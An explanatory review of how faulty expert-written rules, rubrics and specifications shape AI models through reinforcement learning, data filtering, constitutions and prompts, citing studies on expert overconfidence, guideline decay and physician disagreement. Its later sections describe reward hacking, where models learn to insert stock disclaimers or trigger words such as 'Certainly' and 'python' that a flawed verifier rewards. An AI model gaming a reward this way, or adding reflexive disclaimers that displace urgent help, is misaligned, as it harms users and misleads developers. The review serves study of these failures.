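# How errors in expert-written safety rules propagate into trained AI behaviour

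## Safety rules, the ways they can be wrong, and how they enter training

Developers rely on written rules to shape what artificial intelligence (AI) systems do. A physician may draft the criteria for a good medical answer, an engineer may cap how hard a driverless car can brake, and policy staff at an AI company may specify what a chatbot should refuse. Here, a rule is an expert's written statement of what a system must, must not or should do. A rule error is a mismatch between a rule's wording and what its author was trying to bring about.

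A nurse who finds a bad instruction in a handbook can ignore it, but training offers no similar chance to reject it. Training turns the instruction into a tendency that recurs across the model's conversations, often when the instruction itself doesn't appear in them.

A specification, or spec, is a document that collects the rules and principles an AI model is meant to follow. Some developers call theirs a constitution. A rubric is a weighted list of criteria for scoring an AI answer, often written for a single question. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats constitutions and rubrics as the same kind of object at different levels of generality, since a constitution applies to every input and a rubric only to the input at hand.

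Much of the evidence on rule errors comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts. The model produces several answers to a question, and a verifier, the program or model that decides whether an output meets a rule, grades each one. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over many rounds this changes the model's policy, which is its way of choosing outputs or actions. Researchers call the score the reward, or the proxy reward when they want to stress that it only stands in for the outcome people want. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained their model on about 12,500 medical questions, with 16 answers to each question and five passes through the set.

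When the verifier works from a rubric, the reward is a weighted share of the criteria met:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the verifier judges that the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not, so $R$ runs from 0 to 1. A rubric can also list faults, and an answer earns credit for avoiding them.

### Kinds of rule error

One rubric item can illustrate every kind of rule error: "The response advises the user to consult a healthcare provider before taking any action." Mahmoud and colleagues give it as an example of the safety disclaimers in RubricHub, a collection of about 110,000 questions with rubrics. Language models, not doctors, drafted these rubrics, merged them and made them harder to satisfy (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). But physicians write very similar items. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with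 physician-written rubrics, includes "Advises speaking to a healthcare professional for a proper evaluation." Safety disclaimers carry 8.4% of the rubric weight in the RubricHub sample that Mahmoud and colleagues sorted, and 18.6% in HealthBench.

The rubric item "consult a healthcare provider before taking any action" is wrong for a cardiac arrest. Someone whose father has collapsed and stopped breathing needs to call an ambulance and start chest compressions at once, and the item tells them to wait. Suppose a rubric for that question gives 5 points for telling the user to call emergency services, 5 for telling them to begin compressions, and 2 for the consultation item. An answer with only the two correct instructions scores 10/12, or 0.83. An answer that puts the consultation advice before them scores 1.0, so training favours the worse answer. These weights are invented, but any positive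 weight for the consultation item would produce the same ranking. Whether a rule is wrong depends on where it is applied, and the same wording may be sound for a question about a new supplement. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025), a paper on having models deliberate over a specification as they answer, includes a health specification that treats the two situations differently. Ordinary health questions get self-care steps followed by a referral, while signs of a life-threatening condition trigger a separate warning to seek care immediately.

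The item is also incomplete because it covers only one sentence of the answer. An answer could recommend ten times the safe dose of a painkiller, close with the required advice, and earn full credit on this item. The item also does not require the answer to be useful. *AMARIS* (2026) describes a system for revising rubrics during reinforcement learning and includes a medical rubric that addresses this second gap. The revised version still rewards a referral when there is real uncertainty, but adds that stock consultation advice must not replace useful low-risk guidance. It weights the referral at 0.40 and practical next steps at 0.75.

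The distinction between wrong and incomplete rules is not sharp, since one could describe the cardiac arrest example as a missing exception. A workable test is to call a rule wrong if a model causes harm by obeying it, and incomplete if obeying it only fails to prevent some other harm.

Two rules contradict each other when a model cannot satisfy both in the same case. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* has a rule similar to the consultation item: on medical, legal and financial matters, the model should inform the user without giving definitive advice, and should add a short disclaimer or a recommendation to seek licensed help when appropriate. Another rule says the model should answer a question directly instead of listing facts. The two conflict when a user who gets dizzy on standing up asks what is wrong. OpenAI resolves such conflicts by giving every instruction a level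 of authority, which from highest to lowest is root, system, developer, user or guideline. The medical rule has developer authority, so it outranks the rule on directness, which is a guideline. The *Model Spec* therefore marks the bare reply "You have orthostatic hypotension" as a violation, and approves a reply that explains this likely cause and then lists the signs that call for a doctor. A rubric has no such ranking, so when two of its items conflict, the one with more weight prevails, even if nobody intended it to.

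A stale rule was right when its author wrote it but has since become outdated. The consultation item would become stale for a particular medicine if a regulator moved that medicine from prescription to open sale, because seeing a doctor would then delay a treatment that the patient could safely begin alone. Progress in AI can also make a rule stale. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), its rule on being clear and direct required earlier models to show their work before answering hard calculation problems, but current models learn to do so through reinforcement learning anyway. That rule merely became unnecessary, but a stale medical rule can cause harm, and readers can't tell from its wording that it is out of date.

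### Routes from a rule to behaviour

The effect of a rule error depends partly on the form in which the rule reaches the model. Developers use five main routes and often combine them.

The rule can become a score, as in the reinforcement learning just described. Mahmoud and colleagues gave the rubric only to the verifier. The model saw only the user's message during training, so it could not question the rule's wording. The verifier is instructed only to judge whether the answer meets each criterion. For items that describe faults, the instructions specify that it should report this "and not whether the response is good or not". Only the rubric's author, or an engineer who reads a sample of high-scoring answers, is left to notice an error in the rule. A rising reward curve will not help them find it, because the curve measures agreement with the faulty rule.

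A rule can also limit or block actions. A constraint caps how much of some measured harm a policy may cause, and in training the model typically receives a measure of that harm alongside its reward. A shield removes forbidden actions before the policy can choose them. Developers place similar barriers around finished products. OpenAI, for example, counts monitoring and policy enforcement among the layers outside the model. If a developer turned the consultation item into a filter that held back medical instructions until the user had seen a doctor, the person beside the collapsed father would get no instructions. Operators who keep and read a log of blocked outputs could find such cases, but the log would not show what good the blocked answer would have done.

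In the third route, the rule decides which examples the model learns to imitate. Li and colleagues had several models answer each question, scored the answers against the rubric, and kept the best one if it passed a threshold. If none passed, they dropped the question. They used the remaining question-answer pairs, about 30,000, for a first round of training, then used rubrics from the same collection to compute the reward for reinforcement learning, so an error in a rubric can enter training twice. The examples contain complete answers but don't state the rule used to select them. Someone who read a few hundred in a row might notice a doctor's visit recommended where it makes no sense, but most examples would look fine individually. The reader also couldn't see the good answers that a bad rule had filtered out.

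Developers can also train the model on the text of the rules. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic began using on its Claude models in 2023, has a model criticise and rank answers using a list of written principles. Deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method, teaches a model to reason over the text of a specification before it answers. Anthropic published a constitution in January 2026 and says Claude uses it to generate training data, including documents that help Claude learn the text, conversations where the text is relevant, answers that follow it, and rankings of possible answers. The same document therefore enters training by several routes. With these methods, the model sees the wording of the rules and often the reasons for them, which it can compare with its other knowledge. If the developer publishes the text, outsiders can also look for errors. Anthropic acknowledges that specific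 rules can work out badly in unforeseen situations, and gives this as one reason for explaining its principles at length.

Finally, the quickest way for a developer to introduce a rule is to give it to the model at run time, in a message that accompanies the user's request. Mahmoud and colleagues placed the rubric in the prompt of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, before any rubric training. On medical questions, a panel of three stronger models gave its answers 0.75 of the available reward, against 0.25 without the rubric. Reinforcement learning with a weak verifier never raised the score without the rubric in the prompt above 0.38. Bad criteria can presumably take effect as quickly as good ones. But the prompt also included an instruction to stay truthful and safe if a criterion would require falsehood or unsafe content, and a score alone cannot convey such an exception. OpenAI's specification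 has a similar exception, under which an instruction does not apply if the model suspects it is mistaken. The model can therefore catch an error in the rule, and so can the developer, who can correct the message without retraining anything. Users who see an odd answer usually cannot see the instruction that produced it.

### Faulty rule, faulty check, faulty learning

When a model trained on rules misbehaves, the rule may not match what its writer intended, the verifier may have misapplied the rule, or the model may have failed to learn it. People easily confuse these three errors because each produces a bad answer.

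If a model tells the person in the cardiac arrest case to see a doctor first, it has learned the consultation item, and the item is at fault. The item does make sense for a question about a new supplement. There, the check is at fault if a careless verifier gives credit to an answer that recommends starting today and telling a doctor at the next check-up, just because it mentions a doctor. If the rule and the check are both sound, but the trained model still omits the advice when a user writes in a language that was rare in training, the learning failed.

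Verifiers misapply rules fairly often. Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate verifiers with the majority verdict of their three-model panel. On medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and common choice, gave a false positive (accepting what the panel rejected) in 10.3% of judgements and a false negative (rejecting what the panel accepted) in 6.8%. The corresponding rates for the stronger GPT-OSS-120B were 4.8% and 3.2%. Errors also arise in training, and OpenAI lists several reasons why its models depart from its specification. Training can lag behind changes to the text or accidentally teach something inconsistent with it, and it cannot cover every situation. A model may also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations.

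The distinction matters because the remedies differ, and the wrong one can make things worse. A stricter verifier and more thorough training will make the model follow a faulty rule more closely. Errors can also cancel out. For example, a lenient verifier that accepts "call an ambulance and start compressions" as consulting a healthcare provider compensates for the error in the consultation item.

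Mahmoud and colleagues score the same answers twice more to tell a faulty check from a faulty rule. Stronger judges using the same rubric expose the verifier's mistakes, and strong judges without the rubric show where the rubric favours worse answers. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looks for specification faults by comparing models. The researchers gave dilemmas to five OpenAI models and had three AI models, one of which was also among the five, judge the answers against OpenAI's specification. All five failed together in 1.1% of randomly chosen dilemmas, but in 5.1% of those where they disagreed strongly about what to do. If five quite different answers all break the rules, perhaps no answer would have kept them, and the researchers did find contradictory and ambiguous principles when they read such cases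 closely. Shared failure suggests a fault in the specification but doesn't prove one, since models from one company also share training methods and may share their defects.

The judges in that study had the full specification, yet any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same principles. When a rule reasonably supports two readings, a better verifier cannot determine which one its author meant, so the wording of the rule needs to be fixed.

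## How often expert-written rules are wrong

A rule can go wrong when an expert forms a judgement, when a committee turns judgements into a guideline, when someone writes a rubric from the guideline, or when annotators apply the rubric. Researchers have studied all of these stages, but they have mostly measured disagreement, which requires only two experts and a question, whereas measuring error also requires a known answer. Experts who learned from the same textbook can agree and be wrong. Experts can also disagree without anyone being mistaken, for instance about how much risk a patient should accept.

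### Expert judgement

Many rules contain a number, such as a maximum dose or a braking limit, and the expert who picks it is usually unsure of it. Psychologists test how well people judge their own uncertainty by asking them for ranges that they are 90% confident contain the true value. If an expert is well calibrated, about 90% of these ranges contain it.

People's 90% ranges typically contain the true value only about 50% of the time, according to McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv's *Overconfidence in interval estimates*. The researchers asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California San Diego about both the industry and the university. Both groups were about as overconfident on the subject they knew as on the one they didn't, although the midpoints of their ranges were closer to the truth on the subject they knew. Specialists who judged reliability for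 the Australian Department of Defence did worse, with 90% ranges that contained the true value only 36% of the time on average.

Part of this overconfidence comes from the question format. Mandelkern and a co-author argue that asking for a range encourages people to give a narrow, informative answer even if it is less accurate, and that the same people look far less overconfident when asked in other ways. But people are also overconfident when they aren't asked for ranges. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), national security officials estimated the chance that various statements were true. Statements they rated at 90% were true 58% of the time. These were survey answers, and officials might do better in a formal analysis. Overconfidence is harder to see in rules, because a reader can't tell from "always" or "never" whether the author was 99% sure or 70% sure.

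The best-known way to deal with overconfident experts is the classical model of structured expert judgement, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988. It tests experts before relying on them. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, explain the procedure. Analysts mix the questions they care about with seed questions from the same field, whose answers they know or will soon learn. For every question, each expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These three figures divide the possible values into four bands, and a well-calibrated expert's true values should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The expert's statistical accuracy is

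$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ \ge\ 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of seed questions, $s_i$ is the share of true values that fell in band $i$, $p_i$ is the share that should have, and $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. $C$ is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do this badly through bad luck. Colson and Cooke give a simpler version of the same reasoning. On ten seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should miss about once with a 90% range. Such an expert would miss three or more times in 7% of cases, and five or more times in only 0.2%.

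An expert could score well on accuracy by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also gives each expert an information score $I$, which rises as the ranges narrow. The weight of expert $e$ is proportional to $C_e I_e$ if the accuracy score $C_e$ reaches a cutoff, and zero otherwise. Within a panel, $C$ typically varies by several orders of magnitude and $I$ by a factor of only about three, so nobody can make up for poor accuracy with narrow ranges.

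In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, nine specialists answered 13 seed questions, on matters such as the weight of fish landed in 2006, before the official figures came out. Their accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. Weighting the specialists equally gave the panel a score of 0.044, below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical tests. Weighting them by performance, which meant ignoring seven of the nine, raised the panel's score to 0.93.

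That panel was not unusual. Colson and Cooke analysed 33 panels from 2006 to 2015 and found that only 87 of 320 experts scored above 0.05. About a third scored below 0.0001. They also cite a review of six panels in which experts' rankings of one another matched years of experience and publication records, but not performance on the questions. AI developers who choose rule writers by reputation may therefore fail to pick experts who know the limits of their knowledge.

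*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the data to 49 panels and 530 experts. The researchers set the weights using 80% of each panel's seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 panels. The gain came from narrower ranges, since performance weights had slightly lower average statistical accuracy (0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights). Cooke has an interest in the result, but the data are public.

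Cooke and colleagues also warn against averaging the ends of experts' ranges. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the average is 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. A committee that sets a dose limit midway between its members' proposals can make the same mistake.

### Clinical guidelines

Guideline committees pool the judgement of many experts and review the published evidence, which should remove some individual error. One way to estimate how much remains is to check whether the next edition keeps each recommendation. Neuman and colleagues (2014), in the medical journal *JAMA*, did this for 619 recommendations from American cardiology guidelines, all in the strongest class. The next edition kept 80%, downgraded or reversed 9% and omitted 11%. Committees kept about 90% of the recommendations based on several randomised trials, compared with 81% of those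 based on opinion.

These figures are not error rates. A committee may drop a recommendation because it has become too obvious to print. A reversed recommendation may have been right on the evidence available at the time, which makes it outdated rather than wrong. A committee may also keep a mistaken recommendation for decades if nobody runs the trial that would expose the mistake.

Shekelle and colleagues (2001), also in *JAMA*, studied how long whole guidelines stay valid by surveying experts and searching for new evidence on 17 guidelines from a US federal health agency. Seven needed a major update, six needed a minor one and three were still valid; the researchers reached no conclusion about the remaining one. They estimated that half of such guidelines go out of date within 5.8 years. A guideline can need an update while most of its recommendations remain sound, so this figure overstates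 the risk for any single rule.

Guidelines still go out of date because each update requires convening many experts in a formal process, so updates are rare (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026, *Position*). The paper gives the example of OpenEvidence, an AI service for doctors that cites guidelines and similar sources. In planning treatment for a Mayo Clinic patient, it followed 2018 guidelines that rely on a widely available proxy measure, and it ignored the patient's more precise laboratory results. Newer guidelines existed, but the answer did not indicate that they might treat those results differently.

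Official documents can also be incomplete by design. A US drug label sets out a medicine's approved uses and limits how its manufacturer may market it. It doesn't cover off-label use, which makes up 30% to 80% of prescribing in some specialties. Kaul and Khurshid tested two automatic checks from an existing medical benchmark, in which Google's Gemini model compares a proposed answer with the drug's label. They wrote a multiple-choice question about a real patient whose recurring pancreatitis cleared up after she took ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, off-label. The wrong answer, "ineffective", passed both checks.

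When given the published case report, Gemini chose the right answer, and it still rejected the drug for an invented patient whose pancreatitis seemed to come from alcohol. Its reasoning was adequate, and the error came from treating the label as a complete account of what works. This is a single constructed example, and the benchmark also has pharmacists check its questions, so the example shows how such an error arises but not how often.

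### Physician-written rubrics

HealthBench has the largest public body of data on how doctors apply rubric criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) covers 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians, each recording whether an answer met a criterion. Physicians who graded the same answer on the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The HealthBench paper reports 55% to 75% agreement between physicians, and a similar range between physicians and GPT-4.1, the model that grades answers in the benchmark.

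Much of the 77.5% agreement could be due to chance. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, and two graders who each marked criteria as met at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time.

Borgohain and Mariathas tried to find out where the disagreement between physicians comes from. Differences in strictness between physicians account for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria account for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depends on the particular case, and neither medical specialty nor the wording of the criterion explained much of it. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the user's message was ambiguous or left out relevant context, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. Where the message was clear but the medicine was unsettled, they disagreed in only 13.4% of cases, so physicians can apparently agree that an answer handles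 an open question well. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may be inconsistency within individual physicians, which can't be checked because no physician graded the same case twice.

All of this concerns whether an answer meets a criterion, and physicians could agree perfectly about that even if the criterion itself were bad. Kaul and Khurshid show that agreement also reveals little about whether the verdicts are correct. They used the 5,105 HealthBench cases that asked whether an answer was free of factual errors. GPT-4.1 and two physicians graded each case, and all three agreed in 66.2% of them. If they were right in those cases and GPT-4.1 was wrong in all the others, the model's accuracy would be 66.2% and the physicians' about 88%. If GPT-4.1 was instead always right, the physicians' accuracy would be 78.5%. Both possibilities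 fit the records and the finding that GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other.

The records do put an upper limit on the physicians' accuracy. If a yes-or-no question has a correct answer and two physicians disagree, one of them must be wrong. They disagreed in 1,258 of the 5,105 cases, or 24.6%. Since each case has two verdicts, at least 12.3% of all verdicts must be wrong. This is why even the more favourable account puts the physicians' accuracy at only about 88%. Their true accuracy could be much lower, because the data don't show how often both made the same mistake.

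An audit of the criteria would be more useful for estimating rule errors. Kaul and Khurshid checked how many of the criteria in HealthBench Professional are based on official documents. This 2026 successor to HealthBench has 525 conversations started by medical professionals and 1,135 criteria written by clinicians. The check doesn't give an error rate, because a criterion can match a guideline that is itself wrong, or be incomplete in a way that no comparison would reveal. Checking criteria individually also doesn't show whether a rubric as a whole rewards more than it penalises.

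About 86% of the criteria that concern clinical facts or decisions rest directly on a passage in a guideline or similar document. In large studies of actual practice, doctors follow guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time. Some of those departures are mistakes, and others are sensible adjustments to the patient. Kaul and Khurshid suggest that experts given an abstract grading task may fall back on official documents and leave out what they know from treating people. If so, a rubric can repeat a guideline's faults without the corrections that the rubric's author would make when treating a patient.

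*GAPS* (2025), which introduces a rival medical benchmark, makes nearly the opposite complaint. It objects that the original HealthBench's rubrics have no formal link to medical evidence and that the rubric writers set weights without a stated rationale. *GAPS* instead generates rubrics automatically from authoritative guidelines. An auditor could then trace each criterion to its source and find every item that depends on a withdrawn recommendation, but traceability would not ensure that the recommendations themselves are correct.

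### Specifications and the discretion of annotators

A broad safety principle such as "avoid harm" leaves most of the decision to whoever applies it. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this latitude "alignment discretion" and propose a way to measure it. They took two public datasets in which people had chosen the better or safer of two AI answers, and 21 principles from an earlier project on drafting a constitution with public input. They then used GPT-4o to judge which answer each principle favoured, if either. When at least one principle favoured an answer and none favoured the other, they called it a consensus, which in theory leaves the annotator no discretion.

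The human annotators nevertheless chose the other answer in 28.9% of consensus cases in one dataset and 14.4% in the other. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which goes further than the evidence allows. The annotators had never seen the 21 principles, so they weren't disobeying them. The consensus was also GPT-4o's reading of the principles, and some of the annotators' choices may have been better than the ones the principles favoured. The result does show that a list of principles written after the fact poorly describes what annotators taught the model.

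Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, come closer to testing discretion under a detailed specification. At Cisco, they wrote a document for each category of harmful content, with required elements, decision logic, rulings on borderline cases and worked examples. The harassment document is more than 300 lines long. Human annotators and three frontier models from different companies used these documents to label the same 392 conversations from a safety benchmark.

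How often the raters failed to agree unanimously on whether the user intended harm depended heavily on the category:

| Category | Three people, per 1,000 conversations | Three AI models, per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |
| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
| Non-violent crime | 301 | 84 |

Hate speech has a fairly narrow definition, but non-violent crime ranges from copyright infringement to making drugs, and three annotators with the full specification still disagreed on nearly a third of the conversations. Berlin and Swanda argue that the specification is too detailed for a person to hold in mind, so annotators fall back on intuition. They found signs of this in the 91 cases where the majority of annotators disagreed with the majority of models. Annotators often marked a neighbouring category but not the one in question. They also flagged alarming language, such as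 a death threat with no identifiable target, without working through the decision logic.

The models' greater consistency helps find gaps in definitions. When two models from different companies reach different verdicts under the same definition, the definition probably fails to settle the case, and an author can add a ruling. On a set of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, the long documents cut disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57 compared with one-paragraph definitions. But a clear ruling can still be mistaken. For example, the Cisco documents exclude fiction that has no real target. If that exclusion is wrong for some product, every model will apply it the same way, and comparing their verdicts won't reveal the mistake.

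### Turning expert grading into a rubric

Some developers have experts grade examples and then derive rules from the grades, instead of asking the experts to write the rules. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes one such project at the investment company Vanguard. The goal was to train a small model to rewrite a user's question into a better search query, and judging whether a rewrite is good takes expertise.

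The team began with about 100 pairs of questions and rewrites, chosen to include good and bad ones. For each pair, an annotator saw the correct answer and the passages that the rewritten query retrieved, and graded from 0 to 2 how well those passages answered the question. The annotator also graded the rewrite from 0 to 2 on four points that explain the result. The team then turned these explanations into instructions for an AI judge, with a weight for each point. Preserving what the user wanted to know counts for 0.35, naming the key people, places or dates for 0.25, being specific for 0.25, and being a clean single-line query for 0.15. The rubric score is the usual weighted share of criteria met, except that a grade of 1 earns half credit.

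Before training, the team compared the judge's scores with the human grades and checked that the rubric ranked strong rewrites above weak ones, such as verbatim copies of the question. They then used the rubric as a reward, combined with an automatic measure of whether the search had found the answer.

With the rubric, the best version put a passage containing the answer among the top three results for 74.0% of test questions, compared with 71.9% for both the original questions and a model trained on the automatic measure alone. Two AI judges that never saw the rubric also rated the final answers slightly higher. These gains were on Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge search questions, not on the financial documents that motivated the project.

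The validation step is the part most relevant to rule errors, and it is limited. Bansal and colleagues don't report how well the judge's scores matched the human grades. They describe the comparison as held-out, meaning that the rubric hadn't drawn on the grades used, but the same 100 grades also supplied the worked examples in the judge's instructions. A sample this small can also miss rare faults. If a criterion misfires on 1% of queries, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them. They acknowledge that experts' blind spots can pass into the trained model, and they recommend periodic regrading by experts.

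### Faults across a whole rule set

Even a low error rate matters when a system depends on many rules. Suppose that a rule set has 200 rules and each has a 2% chance of containing a fault, independently of the others. The chance that all 200 are sound is $0.98^{200}$, or about 1.8%, so the chance of at least one fault is

$$1 - 0.98^{200} \approx 0.98$$

At an assumed error rate of 2% per rule, a set of 200 rules would contain four faulty rules on average. The error rate would have to be below about 0.35% per rule for the chance of any fault to fall below one half.

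The weakest assumption in this calculation is that errors in different rules are independent. Rules often share an author, a source document or a template, so they tend to be faulty together. Suppose the 200 rules come from 20 guidelines, ten rules from each, and a faulty guideline makes all ten of its rules faulty. If each guideline has a 2% chance of being faulty, the chance of at least one faulty rule drops to 33%. The expected number of faulty rules is still four, so a rule set with any faults has about 12 on average. An auditor who finds one faulty rule should therefore check the others from the same source next.

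An error rate per rule also leaves out contradictions between rules that may each be sound. Two hundred rules form 19,900 pairs. If each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of conflicting, again independently, the chance of at least one contradiction is about 86%. Doubling the number of rules roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so when a developer adds a rule for every new edge case, the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of rules. The calculation also covers only the written text, and programmers can add more errors when they code a hospital's rules into software.

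These probabilities also do not measure harm. A faulty rule about a rare drug interaction may never affect anyone, while a faulty rule about when to recommend a doctor could affect thousands of conversations a day.

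## What a faulty checking rule does to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning applies a rule far more often than any person would. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical training run, the verifier graded about a million answers. Over that many verdicts, some mistakes average out and others accumulate, depending largely on whether they follow a pattern the model can learn. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in mathematics and programming, where researchers can check exactly what a model has learned.

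### From verdicts to a training signal

The verifiers in most of these studies give a yes-or-no verdict, which becomes a reward of 1 or 0. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), turns the verdicts into a training signal by comparing the answers in a group, meaning all those that the model gave to one question. Each answer gets an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

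Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the verifier accepts two of eight answers, the average is 0.25. Each accepted answer has an advantage of about 1.73, and each rejected answer about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely.

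The model learns only from differences within the group. If all eight answers get the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, even if the verdict was wrong.

### Random error

Suppose a verifier's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is good or bad, and on nothing else about it. It accepts good answers at the true positive rate (TPR) and bad answers at the false positive rate (FPR). Since an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, a good answer earns TPR on average and a bad answer earns FPR. The gap between them is

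$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = 1 - \text{FNR} - \text{FPR}$$

where FNR is the false negative rate, the share of good answers that the verifier rejects. Statisticians call $J$ Youden's index. A perfect verifier has a $J$ of 1, a coin toss has 0, and a verifier that accepts bad answers more readily than good ones has a negative $J$.

Subtracting the group average removes the reward that good and bad answers share, so the model learns only from the difference between them. For a verifier that accepts 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, $J$ = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. It will sometimes reward a bad answer over a good one, but over thousands of groups good answers still earn more on average. Its random errors shrink the signal by a fifth but don't change its direction.

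Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does over a whole training run. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives a bad answer to a particular question. In an idealised version of GRPO, with many samples and small steps, $p$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ alone determines the direction. If $J$ is above zero, bad answers die out. If it is below zero, they take over, and at exactly zero the model drifts.

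The size of $J$ affects only the speed. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a $J$ of 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier. The delay is worse late in training if the verifier rejects some good answers, because the remaining error then shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ instead of $1/t^2$. The equation also shows that if the model never produces a good answer to a question, $p$ stays at 1 however accurate the verifier is, because training has no good answers to reinforce.

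They tested the prediction by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Python programs while randomly flipping the unit tests' verdicts. Accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative, but noise lowered the final scores even when $J$ was positive. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that at a $J$ of 0.3 the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without noise. The noisy runs may have been too short to catch up, but developers also have fixed budgets, so a long enough delay would lower their models' final accuracy too.

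### Corrections for known error rates

If errors are random and a developer knows how common they are, simple algebra can undo their average effect. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. The first, which they call the backward correction, replaces the observed reward $\tilde r$ with an estimate of the true one:

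$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

Bad answers have an average observed reward of FPR, which the correction changes to 0. Good answers average FPR + $J$, which it changes to 1. With 10% errors of each kind, the corrected reward is 1.125 for an accepted answer and −0.125 for a rejected one. With 45% errors of each kind, $J$ is only 0.1 and the corrected rewards are 5.5 and −4.5. The averages are still right, but individual rewards vary so much that the model needs far more samples to learn from them.

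The forward correction instead reweights answers so that the expected update points in the right direction, and it requires only the false negative rate (FNR). For example, it can give accepted answers a weight of FNR and rejected answers a weight of FNR − 1. Good answers then have an average weight of zero, and bad answers have an average weight of $-J$, which pushes the model away from them. The false positive rate affects only the strength of this push.

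Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the answers that a rule-based verifier rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, rechecking about 10% of rejections is enough. When the planted errors depended on the format of the answer, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, it raised the score by 1.2 to 2.8 points. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) describes a related method that estimates both error rates from a small set of answers whose correctness is known and assumes that $J$ is above zero.

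Correcting for a faulty safety rule would be harder. To estimate the error rates, experts would have to judge a sample of answers without relying on the rule, and if they could do that reliably, they could probably fix the rule itself. Both corrections also assume that the rule is equally likely to reject any good answer and equally likely to accept any bad one, which is rarely true of a written rule.

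### Systematic error

A written rule produces the same error whenever the same circumstances arise. The rubric item for advising users to consult a healthcare provider gives credit to every answer containing that advice, including the one about the cardiac arrest. Because the error is predictable, a model can learn to exploit it by including the advice, which it couldn't do with a verifier that errs at random.

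Egashira, Vero and colleagues studied the difference in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) by adding errors to a perfect verifier. They trained two models to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training ran for 500 steps with a close relative of GRPO, and each step used four answers to each of 64 questions. Both models got roughly 20% of questions right at the start and about 90% after training with the perfect verifier.

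Some of the planted errors were random, with the verifier accepting 20% or 50% of wrong answers, or rejecting 20% or 50% of right ones. Others were systematic. For false negatives, the verifier rejected right answers that contained a common formatting mark or that were in English. For false positives, it accepted either wrong answers that were close to the right number or any answer containing a chosen word.

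This table gives the share of new questions that each trained model answered correctly on a single try:

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers with the formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
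| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

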